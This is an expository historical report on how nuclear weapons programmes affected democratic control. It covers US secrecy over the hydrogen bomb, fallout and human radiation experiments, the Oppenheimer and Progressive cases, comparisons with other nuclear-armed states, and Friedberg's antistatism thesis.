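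Truman was furious, and barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the hydrogen bomb in public. The newspapers could now debate it, but without hearing from the people who knew most about it. Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. It met twice. On 31 January 1950 it recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the AEC would "continue" its work on the bomb, and secretly ordered that no more official information be released without his approval. In March he secretly approved preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. That month the AEC also persuaded *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and to destroy 3,000 copies already printed.

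A fuller debate would probably not have stopped the hydrogen bomb. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent of Americans supported building it and 18 per cent opposed it. Truman told Lilienthal that people were so excited after Johnson's remark that he had no alternative, and Wellerstein thinks the leak probably forced the decision. But Truman may have been excusing a choice he already preferred, since he also said the Joint Chiefs' case for the bomb made a lot of sense. Some opponents of the bomb did not want a public debate. Bethe feared a public debate would push the Soviets into a race, and Leo Szilard thought Americans were not yet ready to judge the issue.

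Debate could more plausibly have changed the timing and the diplomacy. About half the people in the same poll would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Voters also didn't know how uncertain the science was. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design Teller favoured would not work, and the idea behind a workable bomb came only in 1951. The government didn't declassify the advisers' report until the 1970s. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, then concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their opposition had been basically correct. But Soviet scientists had begun their own urgent programme at about the same time as the Americans, and American restraint might not have stopped them.

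### Fallout

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices in the open air in Nevada. Test managers tried to avoid winds that would carry fallout towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles. As a result, much of it fell on small towns and ranches in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The Atomic Energy Commission repeatedly told the people there that they were in no danger. In May 1953 its chairman, Gordon Dean, noted in his diary that President Eisenhower had suggested keeping the public "confused as to fission and fusion". The entry became public in 1979.

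Some of the people affected by the tests went to court, and although they won no money, the trials brought out a great deal of evidence. More than 4,000 sheep died on ranges downwind of the tests in the spring of 1953. AEC officials blamed poor feeding and cold weather, although some veterinarians who examined the animals had suspected radiation. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge, Sherman Christensen, ordered a new trial after concluding from newly released records that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overruled him. In 1984 another federal judge found the government negligent in ten of 24 test cases that represented nearly 1,200 people, but a higher court held that the law protected such policy decisions from lawsuits.

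From 1951 the AEC told Kodak and other manufacturers of photographic film in advance where fallout was likely to come down, because it was fogging their film. The AEC did not warn dairy farmers, although milk carried radioactive iodine to children's thyroid glands. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer across the country. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct doses some forty years later. Most people survive thyroid cancer, but with a warning, parents could have lowered their children's risk by giving them powdered or stored milk for a few weeks after a test.

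Outsiders learned about fallout fastest when they could measure it themselves. On 11 March 1954, ten days after a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had contaminated 236 Marshall Islanders, the AEC announced that nobody had burns, although many of the islanders did. Five days later a Japanese newspaper reported that the crew of a fishing boat had come home with radiation sickness, and foreign scientists began analysing the ash from its deck. In St Louis, a survey run by the physician Louise Reiss collected thousands of children's milk teeth and reported in 1961 that their strontium-90 levels had risen with testing. This evidence came in time for the campaign that preceded the 1963 test ban.

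Compensation took much longer. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 included an apology from Congress and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in some counties downwind of nuclear tests and later developed certain cancers. People who had taken part in open-air tests could receive $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000. None of them had to prove that radiation had caused their illness. Such proof is almost impossible because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. The programme paid out about $2.6 billion before it expired in June 2024. A law passed in July 2025 revived it, raised the payment for downwind residents to $100,000 and extended it to more areas, including some in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska where people had lived near radioactive waste. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

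### Experiments on people

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safety limits for plutonium workers. None of the patients could expect any benefit, and there is evidence of consent for only one of them. To protect the agency from the people it had harmed, rather than to keep bomb designs secret, an AEC official ordered his staff in April 1947 not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

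The newsletter *Science Trends* reported the plutonium injections in 1976. In 1986 Representative Ed Markey, later a sponsor of the first-use bill, published a report on 31 experiments involving about 700 people. Neither report had much effect. In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*, where readers could see their names, photographs and families. Within weeks the Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, promised to open the files. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which published its *Final Report* in 1995.

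The committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996) reports that most used very small doses of radioactive tracers, so the total is a poor guide to how many people suffered physical harm. Some cases were much worse. At a school in Massachusetts, researchers fed boys breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers without telling their parents it was radioactive. In Oregon and Washington, researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners. The committee also investigated deliberate releases into the air. In December 1949, operators at Hanford released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, many times a normal day's emissions, to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Nearby residents did not learn of it until 1986.

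FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that, on the evidence available, the radiation had probably done less physical damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty had done to people, communities and the government itself. This is hard to test, because nobody can measure cancer and lost trust on the same scale, and poor records made the physical harm difficult to count. The judgement explains why the committee treated concealment as a wrong in itself. A patient who unknowingly received a harmless tracer had still lost the chance to refuse it. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

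### Oppenheimer's clearance

Experts need a clearance to keep learning nuclear secrets, and the government can take it away. The Nation's *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb* recalls that the magazine's editors opposed the bomb in 1950 because they expected it to require a vast security apparatus and repression. By then the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were compiling complaints about the bomb's critics. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb programme on a train. Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* describes the document as a "bureaucratic weapon" against its creators' political enemies. That November William Borden, who had directed the committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

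Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets in December 1953. The AEC's charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his prewar links with Communists. After a closed hearing in April and May 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed four to one, with Henry Smyth dissenting. They had some grounds, since Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. They also denied that they were punishing him for his opinions. But the FBI had recorded his conversations with his lawyers and passed what it learned to Strauss, who now chaired the AEC. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see much of the evidence. The decision came one day before his consulting contract was due to end.

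Secrecy made the accusation against Oppenheimer harder to answer. Outsiders could not read the advisers' 1949 report, so they could not see that eight people had signed its opinions and that many of their reasons were technical. No one can count the scientists who kept quiet afterwards, but they had seen their most famous colleague lose his access after giving unwelcome advice. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision to revoke his clearance because the AEC had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether a fair hearing would have restored it.

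### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine with about 40,000 readers, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the rough design from published material and interviews. He and the magazine's editors wanted to show that such secrets mainly discouraged citizens from asking questions. The Department of Energy said the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

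American courts hardly ever forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government could not justify a ban. Judge Robert Warren treated the *Progressive* case differently because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to ask for an injunction, and because the article contained technical details of a weapon instead of history. He temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The editors could not hear some of the secret evidence without accepting clearances, which would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell the editors what they had heard. Warren feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation. Russel Ayres had predicted in 1975 that judges would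 reason this way about stolen plutonium.

The government had some reason for its fear, since only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time. But the secret was already getting out. In May a researcher for the defence found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator, and a small newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

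The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the Constitution allows the government to control private ideas as Restricted Data. Under a settlement in September 1980, the government released about 95 per cent of the secret court papers and promised not to prosecute. The defendants had spent about $250,000. For five years, people could read some of the remaining papers but not quote them. Quist describes this as the only case in which the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. Private parties have usually complied when the government asked, as *Scientific American* and the centrifuge companies did.

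### How late is too late?

The delay between an official action and its disclosure ranged from about two weeks to 60 years. The final column shows what citizens could still influence once they knew.

| Subject | Official action | Disclosure | Delay | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb proposal | Advisers' report, October 1949 | Newspaper, November 1949 | 19 days | The decision, for ten more weeks |
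| The advisers' reasons | The same report | Declassification, 1970s | About 25 years | The historical verdict |
| Pacific fallout | Test, March 1954 | Japanese press, March 1954 | 15 days | Later open-air tests |
| Nevada fallout records | Tests from 1951 | Hearings and lawsuits, from 1979 | Up to 28 years | Compensation |
| Hanford iodine release | December 1949 | Declassification, 1986 | 36 years | Health studies and lawsuits |
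| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | Newsletter, 1976; patients named, 1993 | About 30 to 48 years | Payments and consent rules |
| Oppenheimer hearing | April–May 1954 | Most of the transcript, June 1954; the rest, 2014 | Weeks to 60 years | His reputation |
| *Progressive* article | Ban, March 1979 | Newspaper, September 1979 | Six months | Secrecy policy |

The secrets that came out quickly were those with evidence outside the government's control, in a television transcript, on the deck of a Japanese boat or in physics that anyone could study. When the only evidence was in official files and the victims did not know that anything had happened to them, officials could keep the secret until after they had retired.

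Disclosure after thirty years can still bring payments, apologies and better rules. In 1997 Clinton ordered stricter consent requirements for secret research on people, and officials who expect their files to become public may behave more carefully. But such accountability is a poor form of democratic control because it comes too late to change what the government did. By the time Americans read the AEC's records on Nevada fallout, open-air testing had been over for more than fifteen years. Voters could not remove the officials responsible, and the courts would not make the government pay. People living near the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, waited longest for compensation. The Army told them that an ammunition store had exploded. They learned the truth three weeks later, but Congress left them out of the 1990 compensation law and made them eligible only in 2025.

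## Did other nuclear-armed democracies keep control?

The United States might have kept its elections and civilian command because of something peculiar to it, such as its wealth or its constitution. Britain, France, India and Israel offer a rough check, because they too have held competitive elections for almost all of their time as nuclear powers. *Governing the Bomb* (Born, Gill and Hänggi, 2010) collects studies by country specialists of all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea, eight in total. In the four other democracies, elected civilians kept command of the weapons, but legislators and citizens mostly knew less and decided less than Americans did. India also suspended civil liberties for 21 months, starting a year after its first nuclear test.

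### Britain

On 8 January 1947, five months after the American Atomic Energy Act had cut Britain off from further help, a secret committee of six ministers under the prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision, and the committee left out two ministers who had questioned the cost a few months earlier. Parliament learned of it on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister said in answer to a question that atomic weapons were being developed. He declined to say more. Attlee's government also hid the spending in other budgets, much as the US War Department had done in 1944. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that the hidden spending came to about £100 million.

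Secrecy continued long after everyone knew that Britain had the bomb. In the 1960s Britain bought Polaris submarine missiles from the United States, and by 1965 British specialists feared that Soviet defences would stop the warheads. Over the next fifteen years engineers developed hardened warheads and decoys under the code name Chevaline. Both Labour and Conservative governments hid the project from Parliament until January 1980, by which time it had cost about £1 billion. Voters had taken part in four general elections in the 1970s without knowing about it. Hiding how the decoys worked made military sense, but that hardly justified hiding the cost. The Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending, published a highly critical report, and the defence ministry changed how it reported its spending to Parliament.

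Born and colleagues argue that a democratic government would find it extremely difficult to start a large secret weapons programme, because legislators, courts and journalists would scrutinise it. Chevaline counts against this view, although it was an upgrade rather than a new programme, because British governments of both parties kept it hidden despite a free press. The argument is more convincing after 2005, when Britain's freedom of information law took full effect, although that law still exempts much defence information.

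Parliament had a larger part in replacing the submarines that carry Trident, the missile that succeeded Polaris. Tony Blair's government published its reasons for replacing them in December 2006, and on 14 March 2007 the House of Commons approved the plan by 409 votes to 161. Almost 90 Labour members voted against the government, which needed Conservative support to win. On 18 July 2016 the Commons approved the construction of four new submarines by 472 votes to 117. The submarines operate from a Scottish base, and 58 of Scotland's 59 members voted against. During the debate a member asked the new prime minister, Theresa May, whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she said yes. By van Buuren's argument about bluffing, almost any other answer would have weakened the deterrent.

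Ministers could legally have gone ahead without either vote, but a government that lost one would have found it very hard to continue. The votes gave Parliament some real power, though late in the process. The Commons Defence Committee planned a series of hearings on the options in 2006, but the government published its decision before the committee could finish. The committee can question ministers but cannot change their policy.

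Britain's prime minister can order a nuclear strike under powers inherited from the Crown, and no law requires anyone else's consent. In the early 1960s, when Britain expected only four minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, officials accepted that the senior surviving air force officer might have to decide whether to retaliate. Submarines removed the need to decide so quickly, but they carry orders written in advance. Each prime minister writes letters to the submarine captains, who are to open them only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government. Born and colleagues cite the historian Peter Hennessy's claim that John Major's letters let a captain retaliate, sail to Australia, join the American forces or use his own judgement. Officials destroy the letters when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody can confirm this claim and voters never learn what the letters authorised.

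People outside government have changed British nuclear policy little. As many as 400,000 people joined a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament demonstration in 1983, but American cruise missiles still arrived that November. Labour had offered voters a non-nuclear defence policy in that June's election and lost heavily, though for many other reasons as well. In 1999 a Scottish judge acquitted three women who had damaged a Trident installation, on the grounds that they believed international law required them to act. A higher court later rejected that reasoning.

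### France

French officials and scientists worked towards a bomb for years before any government formally decided to build one. In July 1952 the National Assembly approved a five-year plan to make plutonium and rejected, by 518 votes to 100, an amendment that would have barred its military use. Deputies had therefore voted in public to keep the option open, but they did not vote on the steps that followed, including a May 1955 agreement that let the defence ministry transfer money to the civilian atomic energy agency. In April 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test. Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the French chapter for Born and colleagues, quotes a scholar's verdict that the programme combined "minimal political leadership and maximum technocratic direction".

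A revolt over the war in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic a few weeks later. The bomb had no part in this, since France did not yet have one. Charles de Gaulle took power in June 1958, ordered a full weapons programme and tested the first device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Many deputies opposed his plan for an independent nuclear force that year, but his government got it through parliament using a procedure under which a bill passes unless deputies vote to bring the government down.

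In April 1961 four retired generals who wanted to keep Algeria French seized power in Algiers. On 25 April, with the revolt still under way, scientists exploded France's fourth nuclear device at the Saharan test site. Many writers have claimed that the government ordered the test to keep the device away from the rebels. Samy Cohen argues that de Gaulle wanted to show who was in charge, and one nuclear expert concluded from interviews with French officials that the story about the rebels had no serious basis. Tertrais found that some rebels were indeed interested in seizing the site, but he thinks the government brought the test forward partly because of the weather and partly, as Cohen argues, to show who was in charge.

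Whatever the motive, a nuclear device was within reach of an army in revolt, so civilian command was less secure than the outcome suggests. Afterwards nuclear weapons probably strengthened it. Many French officers wanted modern weapons but would have been content with American ones, and they feared that a national force would take money from conventional units. De Gaulle made the national force central to French defence and kept it under his own tight control. Harold Lasswell had expected permanent danger to empower the soldiers, but in France the bomb helped a president to subdue them. (De Gaulle was himself a general, but he held power as a civilian.)

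A trade union leader jokingly called the result a "nuclear monarchy". In 1962 voters approved the direct election of the president, a change de Gaulle wanted partly because he thought whoever controlled the bomb needed a popular mandate. A 1964 decree gave the president authority over the nuclear bombers, and later decrees extended it to all nuclear forces. Tertrais estimated that fewer than 20 people made French nuclear policy. Parliament votes on the money and publishes informative reports, but governments almost never act on its strongest criticisms. In 1995 the highest administrative court held that citizens could in principle challenge the 1964 decree, but dismissed the case before it because the decree did not affect the plaintiffs personally.

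French voters have at least had chances to object. In 1965 they re-elected de Gaulle over François Mitterrand, who opposed the nuclear force. Mitterrand's Socialists accepted it in the late 1970s, before he won the presidency in 1981, and no major party has challenged it since. In an unpublished 2007 poll for the defence ministry, 57 per cent of respondents supported French nuclear weapons and 34 per cent opposed them. Weak parliamentary control has therefore not led to an unpopular policy, but it has left few people able to examine the details.

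### India

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had decided on the test with a few advisers, and her government called it a peaceful explosion. On 25 June 1975 she had a state of emergency declared. Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed the election due in 1976. Of the four democracies, only India clearly failed the test of elections and civil liberties after acquiring nuclear technology for weapons.

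There is little evidence that one event caused the other, although the timing is suspicious. Gandhi had a more pressing reason to act. On 12 June 1975 a court had found her guilty of breaking election law and annulled her election to Parliament, and a large protest movement was demanding that she resign. Russel Ayres's argument would predict that she invoked nuclear secrets or the protection of plutonium, but she did not need to. Her emergency powers came from the constitution, and she could already detain people under a security law passed in 1971. It is also unlikely that the test had made her popular enough to take the risk. According to the Indian chapter in Born and colleagues, approval of the government rose in the days after the test but was back to average or lower within months. A common cause is more plausible, since Gandhi had gathered power in her own office, which made it easier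 to order a secret test and to suspend liberties.

Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977. Her successor, Morarji Desai, opposed nuclear weapons, and India did not test again until May 1998. The governing Hindu nationalist party had promised in its manifesto to take up the nuclear option, so voters had more warning than in 1974. But a small circle again chose when to test. Parliament has debated nuclear weapons several times without deciding much, and it cannot easily examine their cost because the defence budget does not list them separately.

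India's armed forces had less independent control than the American services had in the late 1950s. In 2010 civilian scientists held the warheads, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. This division resembled Truman's arrangement with the Atomic Energy Commission. The division has become harder to maintain since India announced its first nuclear-armed submarine patrol in 2018, because a submarine has to carry complete weapons.

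### Israel

Israel probably had two or three crude nuclear devices by the war of June 1967, but its government has never confirmed having any. Avner Cohen, who wrote the Israeli chapter for Born and colleagues, writes that civilians firmly controlled the programme from the start. David Ben-Gurion, who was both prime minister and defence minister, kept the army out of nuclear decisions, except for a chief of staff he trusted, and avoided a cabinet debate. His aide Shimon Peres raised much of the money outside the state budget.

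Around 1962 Ben-Gurion set up a committee of seven senior members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, to approve the project's budget. They heard classified briefings but could not take notes. Cohen argues that the committee existed to meet a legal requirement while preserving secrecy, rather than to give legislators control. The arrangement resembled the wartime briefing of seven members of Congress, but the Knesset still leaves the subject to a small subcommittee that meets in secret.

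A military censor bars Israeli media from stating as fact that the country has nuclear weapons, so they usually cite foreign reports. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Many democracies would punish someone who revealed weapon secrets, but Israel also stops officials from openly discussing even the existence of the arsenal.

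Surveys have repeatedly found that Israelis support the silence, so Cohen sees a paradox in which citizens have given up their right to know "in a most democratic fashion". Their support matters, since voters may reasonably decide that ambiguity makes them safer. But they cannot judge the policy's drawbacks or the safety of the ageing Dimona reactor, and they would struggle to tell if the policy had gone wrong. Israel has continued to hold elections throughout. Palestinians in the occupied territories cannot vote in them, which seriously limits Israeli democracy, but that limit arose from the occupation rather than the bomb.

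The table applies the report's five tests to the four countries.

| Test | Britain | France | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian command | Held | Held, despite the 1961 revolt | Held | Held |
| Legislative control | Weak until 1980; major votes in 2007 and 2016 | Votes on money, little say over policy | Debates, but hidden costs | A few members, in secret |
| Outside pressure | Large protests, little effect | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
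| Public knowledge | Poor at first, better since 1980 | Useful reports, closed decisions | Poor on costs | No official acknowledgement |
| Elections and liberties | Survived | Survived after 1958 | Suspended 1975–77, then restored | Elections continued |

### Pakistan, South Africa and Sweden

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and on 12 October 1999 the army overthrew its elected government. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had just tried to dismiss the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf. Generals had also seized power in 1958 and 1977, long before the tests, so they did not need nuclear weapons to stage a coup, but the weapons may have contributed indirectly to this one. Earlier in 1999 Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and some analysts think nuclear weapons made the generals bolder. Sharif's decision to withdraw then damaged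 his relations with the army.

Pakistan is better evidence that nuclear command depends on the rest of the political system. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a civilian, began the weapons programme in the 1970s. According to the Pakistani chapter in Born and colleagues, the only period of exclusively civilian control ended when the army overthrew him in 1977. Musharraf's government set up a mixed civilian and military command authority in February 2000. The prime minister later became its chairman, but the army kept most of the influence, and by 2010 Parliament had never debated the arsenal's development or use.

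South Africa had nuclear weapons but was not a democracy. The black majority could not vote in national elections, so it had no say in building the bombs or in giving them up. The white minority government secretly built six. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, had them dismantled by 1991 and told Parliament only in March 1993, a year before the first election open to all adults. He said the country no longer needed them because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola. Critics suspect that he also wanted to keep the bombs from a government led by the African National Congress. Both reasons may be true, but officials destroyed many of the records that might settle the matter.

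Sweden had the scientists and reactors to attempt a bomb, and its military commander publicly asked for one in the 1950s. Newspapers, churches and political parties argued about it for years. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats opposed the bomb from 1956, and the party split so badly that its leaders put off the decision. Public opinion then turned strongly against the bomb, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Slocombe nevertheless lists Sweden among the countries where a very small circle made the decision with minimal parliamentary or public input, even though this history looks like a clear case of citizens stopping a weapon.

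The two accounts are partly compatible. Open argument made it politically dangerous for the government to approve a bomb, while ministers and officials settled the details in private. In 1985 a Swedish magazine revealed that military researchers had gone further towards a weapon than the public had understood. Public debate probably helped to end the Swedish option, but the expectation of American help in a war also mattered, as did cost, because the armed forces would have had to give up aircraft and ships.

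### Who can order a strike?

The eight country studies in Born and colleagues support Slocombe's finding that the authority to use nuclear weapons formally belongs to the executive, and never to the armed forces alone. Even in China, which has no competitive elections, Communist Party leaders control the weapons. Executive control is a poor sign of democracy because dictators also want obedient generals.

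Some countries require more people to take part in a launch than the United States does, though this may not give any of those people a veto. Van Buuren reports that France requires two military officials to verify a launch order, and that Israel requires two people to authorise a launch. The Israeli rule is potentially the stronger check, because someone who authorises a strike can refuse, whereas someone who verifies an order mainly confirms that it is genuine. The French presidential office and armed forces also hold separate codes, but Tertrais stresses that the process needs few people and depends closely on the president.

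Russia shows that the number of people involved in a launch decision can be a misleading measure of control. Born (2007), in *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons*, says the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff jointly control the release codes, so the president cannot act alone. But Alexei Arbatov, a former member of the Russian parliament who wrote the later chapter on Russia, explains that the system can authorise a launch even if two of the three are out of action. The extra people may restrain a reckless president in peacetime, but in a war they also serve as backups.

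None of these rules gives a legislature a vote. Van Buuren points out that if India and Pakistan went to war, India's 1.4 billion people would have no more representatives in the launch decision than Pakistan's much smaller population.

### How much does the comparison prove?

With the United States, these cases make five established democracies that have kept nuclear weapons for decades. None became a lasting dictatorship, which is strong evidence against the claim that the bomb makes despotism inevitable, but only weak evidence that the bomb is harmless. Most established democracies without nuclear weapons also survived, so these five would probably have survived even if the weapons made collapse somewhat more likely. The five cases are also not fully independent. Britain, for example, relies on American missiles, and newer nuclear states have learned from the procedures of older ones.

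The secrecy is more informative because it appeared under such different governments. Attlee led a socialist party in a parliamentary system, Ben-Gurion led a new state surrounded by enemies, and a series of short-lived coalitions governed France. All three countries advanced towards a bomb without a full public decision. Control then widened a good deal in Britain and the United States, but very little in Israel. Robert Dahl hoped that elite control would be temporary. His hope has partly come true in some countries, but there is no sign that time alone brings this about.

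Looking only at democracies that built the bomb also creates a selection problem. If open debate makes a country less likely to build one, as it probably did in Sweden, then the countries that did will tend to be those that avoided debate. Slocombe notes that Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons after considerable public debate, but he also found that most governments that decided against the bomb did so privately. A wish to build weapons that voters might have rejected therefore cannot be the only reason for secrecy.

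## Why did control mostly hold in the United States?

The claim that control mostly held rests on two of the five tests. Civilians kept command of the weapons and free elections continued, so the United States avoided the military rule that Harold Lasswell had feared. The record on the other three tests is much worse. Congress long left nuclear policy to a small committee, courts and protesters had little effect on war plans, and citizens often learned the facts decades late. The explanations for the success also cover different parts of it. Resistance to taxes might help explain why most of the economy stayed civilian, but it cannot explain why generals with unlocked bombs obeyed orders in 1958.

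### Distrust of central government

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) is the most direct reply to Lasswell. It starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that war made the modern European state, because rulers who wanted to survive had to build tax systems, bureaucracies and professional armies. The United States had few dangerous neighbours during its first 150 years and could do without much of this. The Cold War brought the same pressures to America, but they met strong antistatism, a distrust of central government power.

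Friedberg thinks antistatism worked through both institutions and beliefs. The Constitution divides power, so a president who wanted higher taxes or compulsory training had to persuade a separate legislature. Opponents could also call a plan a step towards an all-powerful state, a damaging charge during the contest with the Soviet Union. Some of the highest officials shared this fear and refused powers that leaders elsewhere would have wanted. Friedberg also notes that many southern Democrats who defended states' rights were racists, and that some opponents of big government were only protecting their own interests.

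If Friedberg is right, plans for a more demanding state should have had serious support and still lost. He searched five areas for such plans dating from 1945 to about 1961. The Claremont Review of Books's review of his book lists many of the more demanding options, and the Washington Examiner's review, *Fortress America*, summarises what happened instead.

| Task | Heavier option | What happened |
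|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Higher taxes and economic controls | Presidents cut taxes about as often as they raised them |
| Raising manpower | Military training for all young men | Congress kept a selective draft |
| Making weapons | Public arsenals and shipyards | Private firms took over much of the work |
| Military research | Central direction | Universities and companies competed for contracts |
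| Supporting industries | Central planning, tariffs and moving factories out of cities | Local resistance defeated the relocation plans, and high tariffs were rare |

Universal military training is the clearest case. In 1945 General George Marshall asked for a year's training for every young man, but the Pentagon later settled for six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Vinson Plans UMT Bill Vote By Feb. 26th* describes the plan that reached the House of Representatives in 1952. Eligible men would train for six months soon after turning 18, then spend seven and a half years in the reserves. The House Armed Services Committee reportedly supported it 27 to 7. Its chairman, Carl Vinson, tried to win over doubters with an amendment to limit the programme's duration. TIME quoted an opponent's answer: "If we never begin U.M.T., we will not have to end it." On 4 March the House voted 236 to 162 to send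 the bill back to committee, according to The Harvard Crimson, and Congress never adopted universal training.

This vote is good evidence for Friedberg because American soldiers were fighting in Korea at the time and the military leadership badly wanted the bill. If Congress could refuse the services then, it could probably refuse them in quieter years. However, Congress rejected only a duty that would have fallen on everyone, and the United States still drafted a minority of young men from 1948 until 1973. The Washington Examiner reports that the share of eligible men drafted fell from 6 per cent in 1953 to less than 0.5 per cent by 1960. The draft grew again during the Vietnam War and took more than 380,000 men in 1966.

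### How much did the country spend on arms?

Defence spending is a rougher measure of mobilisation. The table shows it as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The averages come from the yearly figures in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*.

| Decade | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950s | 10.4% | 14.2% (1953) | 5.0% (1950) |
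| 1960s | 8.7% | 9.5% (1968) | 7.4% (1965) |
| 1970s | 5.9% | 8.1% (1970) | 4.7% (1978 and 1979) |

The share had reached 37.8 per cent in 1944 but fell to 3.6 per cent by 1948, then rose to about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s. The Congressional Budget Office projects 2.8 per cent for 2026, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense Than the Next 6 Countries*. The administration wants more, as the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) explains.

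In the official table, defence took 10 per cent or more of national output in every year from 1952 to 1959, compared with 1.7 per cent in 1940. This was a very large peacetime burden. Friedberg's admirers sometimes understate it. The Washington Examiner, for example, says that defence stayed below 10 per cent throughout the 1950s and 1960s, apart from occasional spikes. The prediction of a militarised economy looks partly right for the 1950s but wrong for the longer run. From 1971 the government spent more on education, health, pensions and other social programmes than on defence, whereas Lasswell had expected rulers to put arms before consumption.

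The totals include conventional forces, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons, and they don't show who limited the spending. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy repeatedly cut the services' requests for new weapons, often against fierce opposition in Congress. This fits Friedberg's claim that leaders restrained themselves, but not the idea that a divided government always favours restraint. Legislators could demand more as easily as less, and members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) often demanded more.

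The arms industry may also have been less private than it appeared. The Washington Examiner objects that many firms depended on government research contracts and employed former officers to sell their weapons. Such a company may be more a partner of the state than a limit on it. Friedberg could answer that even a dependent company has shareholders, rivals and other customers, and that officials cannot simply tell it what to do. But this would not resolve Eisenhower's worry about the industry's influence over government.

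Friedberg's theory explains the rest of the country much better than it explains the nuclear programme, which was the biggest exception to antistatism. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government more complete power over an industry than almost any other peacetime law has. Contractors still ran many of the plants, and Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, so antistatism had some effect later.

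### Did nuclear weapons make a large state unnecessary?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested a simpler explanation in *Defending the National Interest* (1978). Nuclear weapons, he wrote, are so destructive that the United States could have the world's most formidable armed forces "even with a weak government" (quoted in Friedberg). A few thousand bombs could threaten damage that would otherwise require millions of soldiers. On this view, nuclear weapons did much to prevent the garrison state that Lasswell's followers feared they would help create.

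Eisenhower's defence policy supports Krasner. He wanted to contain the Soviet Union without ruining the economy, so he relied more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960, while the nuclear stockpile grew more than tenfold. Britain made a similar choice in 1957, when its government announced it would end conscription and rely more on nuclear deterrence. Yet British leaders had nationalised coal, railways and steel after the war and shared little of the American distrust of central power.

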